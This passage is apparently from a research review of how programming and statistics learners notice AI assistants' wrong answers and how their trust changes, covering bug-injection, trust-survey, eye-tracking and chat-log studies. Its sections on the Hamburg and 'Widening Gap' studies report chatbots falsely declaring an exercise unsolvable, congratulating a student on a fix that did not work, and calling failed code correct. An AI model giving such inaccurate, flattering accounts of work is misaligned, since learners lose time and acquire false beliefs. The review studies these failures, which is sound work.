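Students could receive an injected bug only after writing a prompt good enough to produce correct code, while natural bugs went to students whose prompts had failed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the exercise. The results therefore do not show that injection itself makes bugs easier to fix.

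The two groups also worked on a different mix of exercises. The first-reply figures imply that 81% of the injected bugs came from the two exercises with the highest success rates, counting negatives and finding the last zero, compared with 53% of the natural bugs. Binary addition, which only about half of those who tried it solved, accounted for 16% of the natural bugs and under 1% of the injected ones. The mix cannot explain all the differences between the groups, because the gap in immediate success also appeared within each of the four exercises with enough data to test. The preference for editing injected bugs was clear in only two of those four. A causal comparison would require turning injection on or off at random, which the researchers propose as a next step.

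Students' follow-up prompts suggest that they could often tell whether the assistant had misunderstood the task or made a slip. The researchers classified 204 of these prompts by hand. When a natural bug appeared in the first reply, 30.6% of the prompts changed the function's signature (its name, inputs and type of output) and 27.8% added to the description of the task. After injected bugs at any point in a session, students most often guided the assistant towards a fix (33.0%).

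Reflecting on the assignment, just over half of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about a third were neutral. Around 64% said they understood their own code better than the assistant's, while fewer than 6% disagreed. Many wrote that the exercise gave them practice in reading code and debugging. One compared it to training with chess puzzles, and another valued seeing bugs they would not have made themselves. A third student had decided to try writing code alone first, ask the assistant only when stuck, and use only suggestions they understood.

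These comments are encouraging, but the researchers asked what benefits the activity offered, which invites favourable answers. They did not test whether students became better at debugging.

### Wrong answers in statistics and engineering

Two experiments outside programming come closer to measuring detection, because no failing test alerted the learner. They reached very different results.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot for *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. A press release from Li's university, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), gives the main figures. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult an online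 textbook or search the web. Every reply had a button under it for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The true detection rate could be higher, because some may have noticed errors without pressing the button. Participants who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The design was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, though a gap of 30 points or more is hard to explain that way alone. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

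Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a poor strategy for beginners, who may know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, while those with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and among participants with little prior knowledge of statistics. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, then looked for ways to counter overtrust and cognitive overload, which earlier research had linked to missed chatbot errors.

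Engineering students did much better at a narrower task. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice physics questions, two right and two wrong, and asked them whether each was correct. To find real errors, Deutsch and Oca had given the model a screenshot of each of 46 questions 100 times, then chosen two questions for which it usually gave the same wrong answer.

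The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements, or 7.9%, and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76, or 21.1%. These figures show that they were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, as the paper's discussion notes, although one sentence in its results states the opposite. Twelve of the 16 mistaken rejections came from a single question about electricity and magnetism, so the under-reliance may be due more to that question than to the students.

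Students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions (ρ = −0.36). More confident students also tended to do worse, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Each student made only four judgements, so neither result is very precise. Frequent AI users may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they knew the physics. The survey did not measure effects on learning.

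The gap between 15% and 92% detection probably has several causes. The engineering students had to judge every solution, and all had taken or were taking a relevant physics course. The statistics learners were trying to understand new material, and reporting errors was an extra task. A programming course is more like the statistics lesson, because students ask an assistant for help with things they don't yet understand and focus on the exercise rather than on checking the assistant's answers.

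### Early experiments on programmers

Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 still shape discussion of this subject. Both used assistants that are now outdated, and most participants were more experienced than novices, but how they judged the answers is still of interest.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) 517 questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them university students but only one a self-described beginner, to compare some of ChatGPT's answers with answers by people. The participants had 20 minutes and could run the code and search most of the web, but they failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

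All 12 participants tested at least part of an answer in an editor, and ten said they also read the answers for flawed reasoning. When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable solutions and explanations that seemed logical. These are the presentation cues that the MATCH model predicts people will use. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in answers about it. A sample of 12 is too small to show that expertise doesn't matter.

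Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied security flaws, which ordinary tests often miss because insecure code can work normally until someone attacks it. They randomly assigned 47 people, about two thirds of them undergraduates, to write short programs with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. One task was to add a name and an age to a database. Among participants with the assistant, 36% wrote code that would let an attacker insert database commands through the name field, compared with 7% of those without it.

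Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, but on average rated their own answers as more secure on all five. The overall difference in security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056) after Perry and colleagues controlled for programming experience, student status and security training.

Among people who had the assistant, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more. On a task that required a program to open files only from one folder, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those who gave secure answers. Pitts and colleagues also found that people who missed an error trusted the assistant more afterwards.

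### Warnings, tests and the size of the fault

The share of errors that people caught or repaired varied greatly between these experiments. Each experiment counted something slightly different, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Experiment | What prompted people to check | Evidence that an answer was wrong | Errors caught or repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pădurean and colleagues, programming | General warning | Failing test | 92% of injected bugs repaired, among students who edited first |
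| Deutsch and Oca, engineering | A verdict required on every answer | None | 92% of wrong solutions rejected |
| Kabir and colleagues, programming | A correctness rating required for every answer | Only what people found by running code or searching | 61% of wrong answers identified |
| Li and colleagues, statistics | Request to report problems, with a bonus | Only what people found in the textbook or online | About 15% of errors reported |

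A general warning that an AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough, because people still have to work out which answers are wrong. The clearest evidence comes from non-programmers. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight data analyses, each presented as a plain-language explanation of AI-written code. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes and that some would be hard to notice. The three best performers would earn a bonus worth 75% of their base pay. Every flaw was missed by at least one participant, and some serious ones were missed by all ten.

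Tests are much more specific, since they point to a particular answer and often to the input that breaks it. They may also be necessary for people's trust in an assistant to match its accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with the general public, in which people adjusted to the quality of an assistant's advice only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was just as persuasive as one that had always been right. A failing test is one of the few ways a beginner can get such feedback immediately.

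Still, tests catch only the faults they cover. One participant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues asked the assistant for code to sign a message digitally, added a missing import and wrote tests to check that the code worked. The code passed and the participant submitted it, but it was insecure, and none of the tests checked for security.

A four-character error is easy to miss when reading code, but the Auckland students fixed one quickly once a test had exposed it. A larger fault may be easier to notice but take much longer to fix.

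Virk and Liu found that people noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. In one task, the AI had to find out how sales would change if a product cost between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, the researchers divided the explanation into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed. When they also listed alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail made a simple flaw harder to see.

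Few programming errors are obvious. Kabir and colleagues classified the code errors in ChatGPT's answers and found that only 2% involved incorrect syntax, while 48% involved wrong logic.

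## Trust measured before and after use

To learn whether an assistant's wrong answers raise or lower people's trust in it, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions before and after they use it. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment shows only how much they trust it by then. Gardella and colleagues measured beginners' trust before and after 20-minute sessions, and Shah and colleagues measured advanced students' trust before and after about ten days of use. Neither study found the steady loss of trust one might expect from people who keep running into wrong code.

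### Two trust questionnaires

Gardella and colleagues adapted a scale that Muir developed in the 1980s for people supervising automatic process controls. Participants gave GitHub Copilot a whole number from 0 to 10 on each of five items:

| Item | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Competence | Their confidence that Copilot would help them solve coding problems |
| Predictability | Their confidence that it would behave predictably |
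| Dependability | Their confidence that it would help them avoid errors and bugs |
| Faith | Their confidence that it would help with future programming at work or in a course |
| Overall trust | How trustworthy it was, meaning useful and effective enough to rely on for help with programming |

The researchers combined the first four items into a single score. They gave more weight to the items that best reflected a shared underlying attitude, because a plain average fitted the answers poorly. They could also check that the scale was stable, because participants filled it in after their first session with Copilot and again before their second, without using any AI in between. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 and their averages did not differ significantly, so a change across a session is unlikely to be just noise in how people answer.

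Amoozadeh, Daniels and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Generative AI among Students*, adapted a different questionnaire on trust in automation. Students say how far they agree, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with six statements. In shortened form, they are:

1. I trust the output.
2. The output is as good as a highly competent person's.
3. I know what the system will do next time, because I understand how it behaves.
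4. I believe the output even when I'm not certain it is correct.
5. I have a personal preference for using such systems.
6. Overall, I trust the system.

Researchers often average the ratings of the six statements, but not all of the statements measure whether students expect right answers. A student who has learned that an assistant always fails on large projects could strongly agree with statement 3. A student who finds the assistant convenient could agree with statement 5 while doubting much of its code. The average can therefore rise even if students expect no more right answers than before.

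### Why a single survey cannot show erosion

Amoozadeh and colleagues surveyed 253 students in 2023 at the University of Houston and the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur. Among the 216 who had used generative AI, trust averaged 3.07, almost exactly neutral. Of these students, 103 disagreed with the statement that they believed the output when they weren't certain it was correct, and 45 agreed.

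At Houston, students in a second programming course had an average trust score of 3.23, compared with 2.95 in an operating systems course that students usually take at least a year later. The gap may reflect differences between the two groups, since the operating systems students were different people, doing harder work and probably better able to judge code. They could not have had an extra year of ChatGPT's mistakes, because it had been public for less than a year. Across the two universities combined, Amoozadeh and colleagues found no correlation between trust and years of programming experience.

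Comparing surveys from different years doesn't solve the problem. In autumn 2025, Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (*Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students*, 2026) gave the same six statements, in Arabic, to students at four universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. The 198 AI users averaged 3.11, almost the same as the 2023 figure, although assistants had improved a great deal in between. Students' expectations may have risen along with the assistants' accuracy, or the two groups of students may simply have been different.

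Average trust depends on who answers the survey. Saudi women averaged 2.54 and Saudi men 3.42, a gap about three times as large as the one between the two Houston courses. At Houston, women trusted AI more than men did. A different mix of students could therefore hide a real change in trust or produce a false one.

### Beginners before and after 20 minutes with Copilot

Gardella and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each person's trust four times. Their 27 participants were taking introductory programming courses, 17 at the University of Virginia in spring 2023 and 10 at Virginia State University in spring 2024. Most had tried a general chatbot, but only three had used an assistant made for coding.

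Each participant worked through four 20-minute blocks of Python tasks, two with Copilot and two without. Each block had up to eight tasks, and the next task appeared only when the code for the current one passed its tests. The top two scorers at each university earned a bonus. Participants rated their trust in Copilot before and after each Copilot block.

The researchers then examined the three links in the cycle of trust, acceptance and performance. To measure acceptance, they counted how often participants accepted a suggestion through Copilot's built-in controls, such as by pressing Tab or clicking a button to insert code. Participants did this about 19 times per block on average, with a range from 1 to 69.

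The first link, from trust to acceptance, was the weakest. Each extra point of trust before a block was associated with about 1% fewer acceptances, or 1% more when two unusual participants were left out. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% fewer acceptances per point to 8% more. If two people's ratings differ by three points, the more trusting one might accept anywhere from a quarter fewer suggestions to a quarter more.

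The second link was clearer. Each accepted suggestion was associated with about 2% more tasks solved, which compounds to almost 50% more over 20 acceptances. Copilot's suggestions were probably right often enough on these short tasks to be worth taking. But part of the link may exist because solving tasks led to more acceptances, since each solved task opened a new one and participants who worked quickly saw more code they could accept.

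The third link, from performance back to trust, bears most directly on whether wrong answers erode trust. In the researchers' model, trust fell by 0.46 points over a block, but each solved task added 0.17 points back:

*change in trust = 0.17 × tasks solved − 0.46*

| Tasks solved in the block | Predicted change in trust (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 |
| 1 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.12 |
| 3 | +0.05 |
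| 5 | +0.39 |
| 8 | +0.90 |

The two parts cancel out at 0.46 ÷ 0.17, or 2.7 tasks, so a participant had to solve about three tasks to trust Copilot as much after the block as before it. The median was two, so a typical block lowered trust by roughly a tenth of a point.

The figure of three tasks is imprecise. The confidence interval for the general drop runs from 0.03 to 0.88 points, so even if the gain per task were exactly 0.17, the break-even point could be anywhere from less than one task to about five. The gain per task is more certain, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.26, and it remained significant when the researchers analysed the data in other ways.

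The drop of 0.46 also doesn't measure the effect of wrong suggestions, because Gardella and colleagues recorded which suggestions participants accepted and how many tasks they solved, but did not count wrong suggestions separately. Someone who solved only one task may have received bad code, but may also have read slowly or hardly used Copilot. Some participants may have started with high hopes after watching the training videos, then lowered them once they tried the tool.

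The count of acceptances also missed any code that participants typed out or copied by hand, and it included code that they accepted and then deleted. The deletions may matter a lot, because Gardella and colleagues cite a study of ten developers who kept only about half of the AI code they first accepted. Participants also had little to lose by accepting a suggestion, because they had ready-made tests.

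Higher trust in an assistant doesn't always come with higher acceptance of its suggestions. The Virginia State students rated Copilot 1.17 points higher than the University of Virginia students did, but accepted 58% fewer suggestions. The comparison can't show why, because the Virginia State students also used a 2024 version with a chat window, while the University of Virginia students used a 2023 version without one. Both versions are now well out of date.

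### Advanced students over a ten-day project

Shah and colleagues studied 71 students in an advanced software engineering course at the University of California San Diego in spring 2025. The students were not novices. Most were in their third or fourth year, and about half had never used Copilot. Their coursework involved modifying IDLE, a simple code editor of about 23,500 lines that comes with Python.

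The students responded to Amoozadeh and colleagues' six statements, reworded to refer to Copilot, at the start of an 80-minute lecture. The instructor then explained how language models generate text and demonstrated Copilot's features, including cases where its output was wrong. Students tried a small task and responded to the statements again. They then spent about ten days using Copilot to add a feature to IDLE that jumps from a function call to the function's definition. A solution needed about 30 new lines, but students first had to work out where those lines belonged. They responded to the statements a third time when they submitted the project.

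| Statement | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Output as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14* |
| Knows what Copilot will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58* | 3.83 |
| Believes the output when not certain | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Prefers using Copilot | 2.38 | 2.89* | 2.99 |
| Trusts Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
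| **Average of the six** | 2.71 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise since the previous survey.

Average trust rose by 0.45 points over the whole study, but two thirds of the increase came from the statements about knowing what Copilot will do and preferring to use it. Ratings for the three statements closest to expecting right answers (trusting the output, believing it when not certain, and trusting Copilot overall) rose by less than 0.2 points each, with no significant change from one survey to the next. The students became more familiar with Copilot and liked using it more, but there is little sign that they expected it to be right more often.

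Shah and colleagues also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 35 said it had risen and 12 said it had fallen. After the project, 28 reported a rise and 26 a fall. Of the 35 whose trust had risen during the lecture, 14 lost some of it during the project. These answers are consistent with the rising averages, because rises still slightly outnumbered falls and the answers don't show how large each change was.

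Incorrect suggestions were a leading reason students lost trust in Copilot. Nine of the 12 students whose trust fell during the lecture mentioned incorrect code, as did 14 of the 26 whose trust fell during the project. Eight of those 26 complained that Copilot could not find the right part of the code base.

Yet about nine of the students whose trust rose during the lecture also mentioned incorrect code. They had seen Copilot's mistakes with an instructor there to point them out, and some may have learned better when to rely on it. Errors that learners understand may affect trust differently from errors that surprise them.

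After the project, more than a third of the students remarked that Copilot still needs a competent programmer, meaning that they'd had to do some of the work that it couldn't. One gave it the entire code base as context and asked repeatedly where to add the new menu item, but ended up finding the file alone. Another thought Copilot had designed the feature well but couldn't handle the edge cases, so the student had to tell it what was wrong and suggest a fix.

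Yet these students also agreed more strongly than before that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the project was hard enough for students to see Copilot succeed at some difficult steps and fail at others. Of the students whose trust rose during the project, 29% also made the remark, so it was not always a complaint.

These students were able to search an unfamiliar code base and repair what Copilot had missed. A first-year student facing the same failures might get stuck and lose more trust, or might not notice the missing edge cases and lose none.

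The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of using Copilot from that of the lecture or of answering the same questions three times. The researchers point out that students may also have taken the instructor's demonstration as an endorsement. They did not measure which of Copilot's suggestions students accepted. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust*, a November 2025 news article, announced plans to repeat the study with 200 students.

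### How students react to a tutor's mistakes

Beginners may forgive mistakes even when they notice them. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 students from first and second programming courses two text-chat tutoring sessions. The students had to explain in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The researchers told them one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher played both.

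In interviews afterwards, students described ten occasions when they thought the tutor had made a mistake, five with each supposed tutor. In four cases the tutor had marked a correct answer wrong. In three it had misunderstood a question or answered it incorrectly, and in three it had set a problem that was too easy for a student who wanted a challenge. Students thought less of a tutor after a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it.

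One student wrote that some code copied a list and removed everything except the strings (pieces of text). The code actually removed the strings, but the supposed AI tutor accepted the answer. The student discovered the mistake only when the tutor showed some model answers, and was not surprised: "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess." Another student forgave the human tutor for briefly marking a correct answer wrong, reasoning that humans make mistakes.

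The first student's explanation was false, since a person had made the error, but it may still have helped the student keep trusting the assistant. Vu and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people quickly lost trust in an automated decision aid when they saw it err, but trusted and relied on it more if they learned why it might make errors. A learner who invents a reason for an assistant's mistakes might be similarly reassured, even if the reason is false.

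This evidence is suggestive at best. The students did not rate their trust before and after each mistake, and they met each tutor only once, for about half an hour. None of the errors came from a language model. A person who notices a slip and takes it back may be easier to forgive than an assistant that repeats the same faulty code. Several students also thought the human tutor sounded like an AI, which may have reduced any difference in how they judged the two.

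### Do wrong answers erode trust?

Some beginners trust AI coding assistants less after using them, but the measured losses are small. In Gardella and colleagues' model, a beginner who solved nothing in 20 minutes lost less than half a point of trust on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the San Diego students, more than a third said their trust fell during the project, but the class average did not fall. Neither study isolated the effect of a single wrong suggestion. To do that, researchers would need to plant an error, record whether the learner noticed it, and ask about trust straight afterwards.

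Participants in Gardella and colleagues' study also had tests that showed whether their code worked. Beginners without tests would miss more errors and leave more of the wrong code in their programs, but their trust would probably fall less, as the results of Pitts and colleagues suggest.

Later successes seem able to offset a loss of this size. In Gardella and colleagues' model, three more solved tasks add about half a point, slightly more than the general drop. In San Diego, agreement with the statement about trusting Copilot's output fell by 0.12 points after the lecture, then rose by 0.25 points after the project, though neither change was significant. In the Virginia experiment, trust did not recover during a break from AI, and average ratings were about the same at the start of the second Copilot block as at the end of the first. But the break lasted at most two blocks of solo programming.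 None of these studies followed students for a whole term, so trust may still decline slowly over months.

There is little evidence that a drop in trust makes beginners accept less. Trust measured beforehand did not predict how many suggestions Gardella and colleagues' participants accepted or how much faulty advice Pitts and colleagues' students followed. A typical first Copilot block would have slightly lowered the trust of Gardella and colleagues' participants, yet they accepted 22% more suggestions in their second block, probably just because they had become more used to the tool.

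Students may also rely on an assistant they don't particularly trust because the alternatives are less appealing. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes eight students who compared explanations from AI and human experts on topics such as electrical circuits. They trusted the experts more but relied more on AI, which was always available and let them ask questions anonymously, without fear of being judged.

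Trust might have more influence on what learners accept when a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to undo. Gardella and colleagues studied only the ordinary variation in their participants' trust, and they note that deliberately raising or lowering it could produce larger differences and reveal an effect their experiment missed. A fairer experiment would also remove the ready-made tests, so that learners had to judge for themselves whether a suggestion was right.

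## Observing beginners at work with an assistant

A count of accepted errors leaves out most of what happens between a wrong answer and the learner's next decision. To study those steps, researchers have read chat logs, recorded screens, tracked eye movements and asked students to think aloud. These methods show the order of events, such as whether a student read a suggestion before accepting it and what the student tried when it failed. They are much less useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, because most studies use small groups of volunteers. They also can't establish causes, since students choose when to ask for help, and those who ask most may already be struggling.

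### First-time Copilot users in 2022

In April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, a researcher watched 19 students in an introductory C++ course at a US university use GitHub Copilot for the first time. The study, *It’s Weird that it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023), gave each student 30 minutes to write a program based on the game Minesweeper and asked them to say what they were thinking.

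Seven students sometimes typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab to insert it. The researchers call this a "slow accept" and saw it 14 times. Backtracking was more common. Thirteen students accepted a suggestion and then deleted it without changing anything, 35 times in all, which suggests they inserted the code first and read it afterwards. Slow accepts are harder to interpret because they may reflect unease about inserting a lot of unfamiliar code, but typing code out can also be good practice. Automatic counts based on the Tab key, such as Clover's, can miss slow accepts because the student appears to be writing the code alone.

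A drifting student puzzles over a block of unhelpful code, accepts it, edits it, deletes it and starts again with Copilot's next suggestion. Ten students drifted at least once, and five did so repeatedly. One went through this cycle three times before deleting everything, then accepted code that prompted for input and stored it in a variable that was never used. The student noticed the problem only after spending more time reading the code.

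Seven students spent most of the session trying to get Copilot to produce the code they thought they needed, which the researchers call shepherding. Students who shepherd have a goal in mind, unlike those who drift, who take their direction from the suggestions. Both groups write little code themselves.

One student accepted suggestions for several minutes while talking as if Copilot would also check the program for errors, as the course's automatic grader did. A beginner who believes this may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the code is right.

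Copilot also helped some of these students. It filled in a case one student had not thought of, and it introduced several to two-dimensional arrays, which the course had not yet covered. But the study observed only the students' first half-hour with a version of Copilot that is long out of date. Some of the backtracking may have happened because students were still learning what the Tab key did.

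### Students who finished without understanding

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) added ChatGPT and an eye tracker. It repeated an experiment from before generative AI, in which students had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until it reaches a zero and reports whether more of them were positive or negative. The new participants were 21 of the 27 students in an introductory C++ course at a small US university. Their professor had used Copilot and ChatGPT in class since the first day and often discussed their misleading or wrong answers.

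Twenty of the 21 students finished, the fastest in five minutes. Ten had at least one of the difficulties the researchers recorded, such as solving the wrong problem or keeping a design that could not work. Students with lower course grades took longer (a correlation of −0.73) and had more of the difficulties the AI tools introduced (−0.50).

The paper reports that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the others. These averages appear to place the student who didn't finish in the wrong group. Recalculating from the individual figures gives 32.5% and 25.1%, with a lot of overlap between the groups. The fastest student accepted a third of the suggestions, a higher share than six of the ten who struggled, but first read them carefully and compared them with the task. Another quick student ignored 18 of 20 suggestions, many of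 which were wrong for the task, and finished in under seven minutes. Both had a plan and could tell whether a suggestion fitted it.

A struggling student lost much of a 25-minute session after accepting a line from Copilot that declared five numbered variables. The student kept four, because the task's example happened to contain four numbers, and wrote almost the same code for each. The program passed 1 of 25 tests. The student then realized the program needed a loop, could not write a working condition for one, and asked ChatGPT. The eye tracker showed that the student skipped the explanation and looked straight at the code. After the student copied the code's structure, the program passed every test.

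That line from Copilot was valid C++, so a compiler would report no error. The line was harmful because it misled the student about the task.

Another student received a series of bad answers from ChatGPT about a program whose counters had no starting values. ChatGPT congratulated the student on fixing the code, then gave a hint about the wrong part of it, and then advised bringing back a mistake the student had already corrected. The student pasted the code again and was told it looked correct. ChatGPT identified the missing starting values only after the student, having tested the program, replied that it still wasn't counting negative numbers.

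After the session, several students described their work in ways that did not match the recordings. One said that ChatGPT acted like a teacher, but had deleted their own code and pasted in ChatGPT's program. Another said it had helped validate their own ideas, although they had used it to get a solution. A third copied a program built around a loop, asked the researcher "How does a loop stop?", and then passed every test.

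In the original experiment, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 knew they had failed. Prather and colleagues argue that AI removed this warning for most of the students who struggled, leaving them with an "illusion of competence". The recordings support the claim that students misdescribed what they had done, but they are weaker evidence about what students understood, because nobody tested the students on the finished code. No students in the new experiment worked without AI, so the researchers had to rely on their own judgment that most of those who struggled would have failed without it.

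### A task that made the chatbot fail

In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) studied what students do when an assistant keeps failing. They designed a task that GPT-3.5 could rarely solve and, in November and December 2023, gave it to 37 students from a large introductory Java course at the University of Hamburg. The students could use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and could submit code to an automatic test as often as they liked, but they could not search the web or ask each other for help.

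The task involved `null`, the value Java uses when a variable refers to no object. A program that tries to use the missing object stops with an error. Students received a class called `Dog` with a method that didn't check for `null`. They had to write code that triggered the error, then add the missing check. Passing `null` wherever possible wasn't enough, so they had to trace the code to find where the check was missing.

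The chatbot generated 80 solutions to the first problem, and 7 were correct. On the second problem, 10 of its 13 solutions were correct, as were 88% of its answers to general questions about Java. A student who began with a general question could therefore have formed a good impression of the chatbot just before asking it to solve the first problem, which it seldom did correctly.

Fourteen students never used the chatbot. Of the 23 who did, 17 asked for a complete solution at some point, but few set out to have it do all the work. Their first message came after about six minutes on average, most had submitted at least two attempts before asking for code, and nobody's first submission was the chatbot's solution. Students who used AI more often outside the experiment sent a larger share of requests for code, counting both complete solutions and fixes (a rank correlation of 0.45). For complete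 solutions alone, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

When the chatbot's code failed, many students reported the error and asked for another version. The most common sequence in the logs was a failed submission, followed by a message to the chatbot and then another failed submission. It occurred 49 times, among 17 of the 23 chatbot users. Two students each asked for a fix 13 times. Only two messages in the experiment asked the chatbot to explain an answer that had turned out to be wrong.

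The low success rate helps explain why these loops lasted so long. If each new solution had the same 7-in-80 chance of being right, a student would need about 11 attempts on average to get a correct one. The chatbot users sent an average of only seven messages each, and some of those did not ask for code. The odds may have been even worse in practice, because each new attempt followed earlier mistakes in the same conversation.

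In ten sessions, the chatbot also apologised for its errors, up to 14 times per session. Rahe and Maalej suggest that the apologies may have kept students asking. They cite the same 2003 finding as Vu and colleagues, that people trust an automated aid more when they know why it might err. Their suggestion can't be confirmed from the logs, because the researchers did not ask students what they were thinking.

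Chatbot users spent an average of 26 minutes on the exercise, compared with 15 for the others. The chatbot may not have slowed them down, since students who found the exercise hard had more reason to ask for help. Among students who completed the exercise, the difference in time was not statistically significant.

### The "impossible exercise"

One student in the Hamburg experiment gave up after the chatbot declared faulty code correct. The researchers' account of the log shows how the wrong answer led to that decision:

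1. The student tried to get a solution to the first problem from the chatbot. It made several attempts, none of them correct.
2. The chatbot then changed its answer. It stated that the code in the exercise had no fault, so the problem had no solution. This was false, and it contradicted the exercise, which said that `Dog` was not sufficiently protected against null errors.
3. The student accepted this. In message 33, they concluded that the purpose of the study was to present an unsolvable task.
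4. In message 37, the student wrote that they had fallen for a trick.
5. By message 43, the student had connected the supposed trick with psychology. They then closed the session.

The second step, the claim that no solution existed, caused the harm. Every earlier wrong answer was code that the student could submit and see fail, but this claim gave the student nothing to run. It also explained all the earlier failures, so each failed test now seemed to confirm that the exercise was at fault, when it should have counted against the chatbot.

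The student could have caught the error by rereading the exercise, but only if they trusted the exercise more than the chatbot. Rahe and Maalej worry that inexperienced students may side with a chatbot against their own teacher. The experiment may have made the false answer easier to believe, since the researchers had kept its purpose vague and people often expect tricks in experiments. A student doing ordinary homework might be less suspicious.

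The paper does not give the length of this student's session, but students who did not complete both problems spent 32 minutes on average. The student also lost the chance to learn how the error arises and left with a false belief about the exercise. Only this student received a message that the task was impossible, although the chatbot told another student that a solution would work after that solution had already failed the test.

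A classmate lost time after receiving a correct answer. The chatbot's first solution contained `static`, which the course had not yet taught and the test did not allow. The student reported the error and got a corrected version, but copied only the body of the new code and left `static` in the line above it. They repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there and asked for changes to code that was already right. They submitted a correct answer nine minutes after first receiving one, close to the ten minutes assumed for a mistaken rejection in the worked example of the checking rule.

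### Loops with later assistants

Later recordings show students getting stuck in similar ways, though often on larger projects than a beginner's exercise. *RECAP* (2026), which describes a platform for replaying students' work with AI, includes an 11-minute loop in which a student pasted the same error message into Copilot Chat three times. Each time, Copilot confidently named a different cause and edited the same file. The edit produced a new error, and fixing that one brought back the original. Each step looked like progress because the error message changed, so to notice the loop, the student had to compare the latest message with one from several steps earlier.

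In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, one participant was stuck for an hour, partly because they kept asking ChatGPT about the problem in different ways. Another followed an incorrect plan from ChatGPT, then knew the program needed debugging but didn't know how to debug it. Repeated requests to check and fix code were also the most common type of short conversation in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), which analysed cybersecurity students' use of an AI tutor. Neither group consisted of novice programmers, so these cases show only that the habit of asking repeatedly isn't limited to beginners or to GPT-3.5.

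Pasting an error back can be sensible if the assistant is good enough to fix it. When Pădurean and colleagues asked students in the 2024 Auckland course how they had dealt with failed prompts, a few described pasting in the test results, and one said the assistant then mostly fixed itself "with ease". More said they had gone back to the picture of the problem. These self-reports suggest that the Hamburg loops happened largely because the task was chosen so that the chatbot would fail. With a stronger assistant, fewer students should get caught in a loop, though those who do may be more inclined to keep trying because the assistant has succeeded more often before.

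Assistants may also change the order in which students work. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) compared how students modified existing programs with and without Copilot. They tended to read the code, work out what it did and then write when they didn't have Copilot, but to write a prompt, read the reply and then implement it when they did. A student who doesn't try to understand the existing code has less to compare a wrong reply with.

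### Who does the thinking

A single session can make a habit look like a fixed trait. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, followed first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney for ten weeks. Students kept journals of their conversations with AI, and 105 of the 145 submitted at least one. The researchers sorted all 962 prompts by what the student had contributed, without considering the AI's reply:

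| What the student contributed | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the pasted task, or a bare "fix it" | 15.8% |
| A general factual or how-to question | 25.1% |
| A request for a specific part of the project | 17.9% |
| A request that also stated the constraints the part had to meet | 5.3% |
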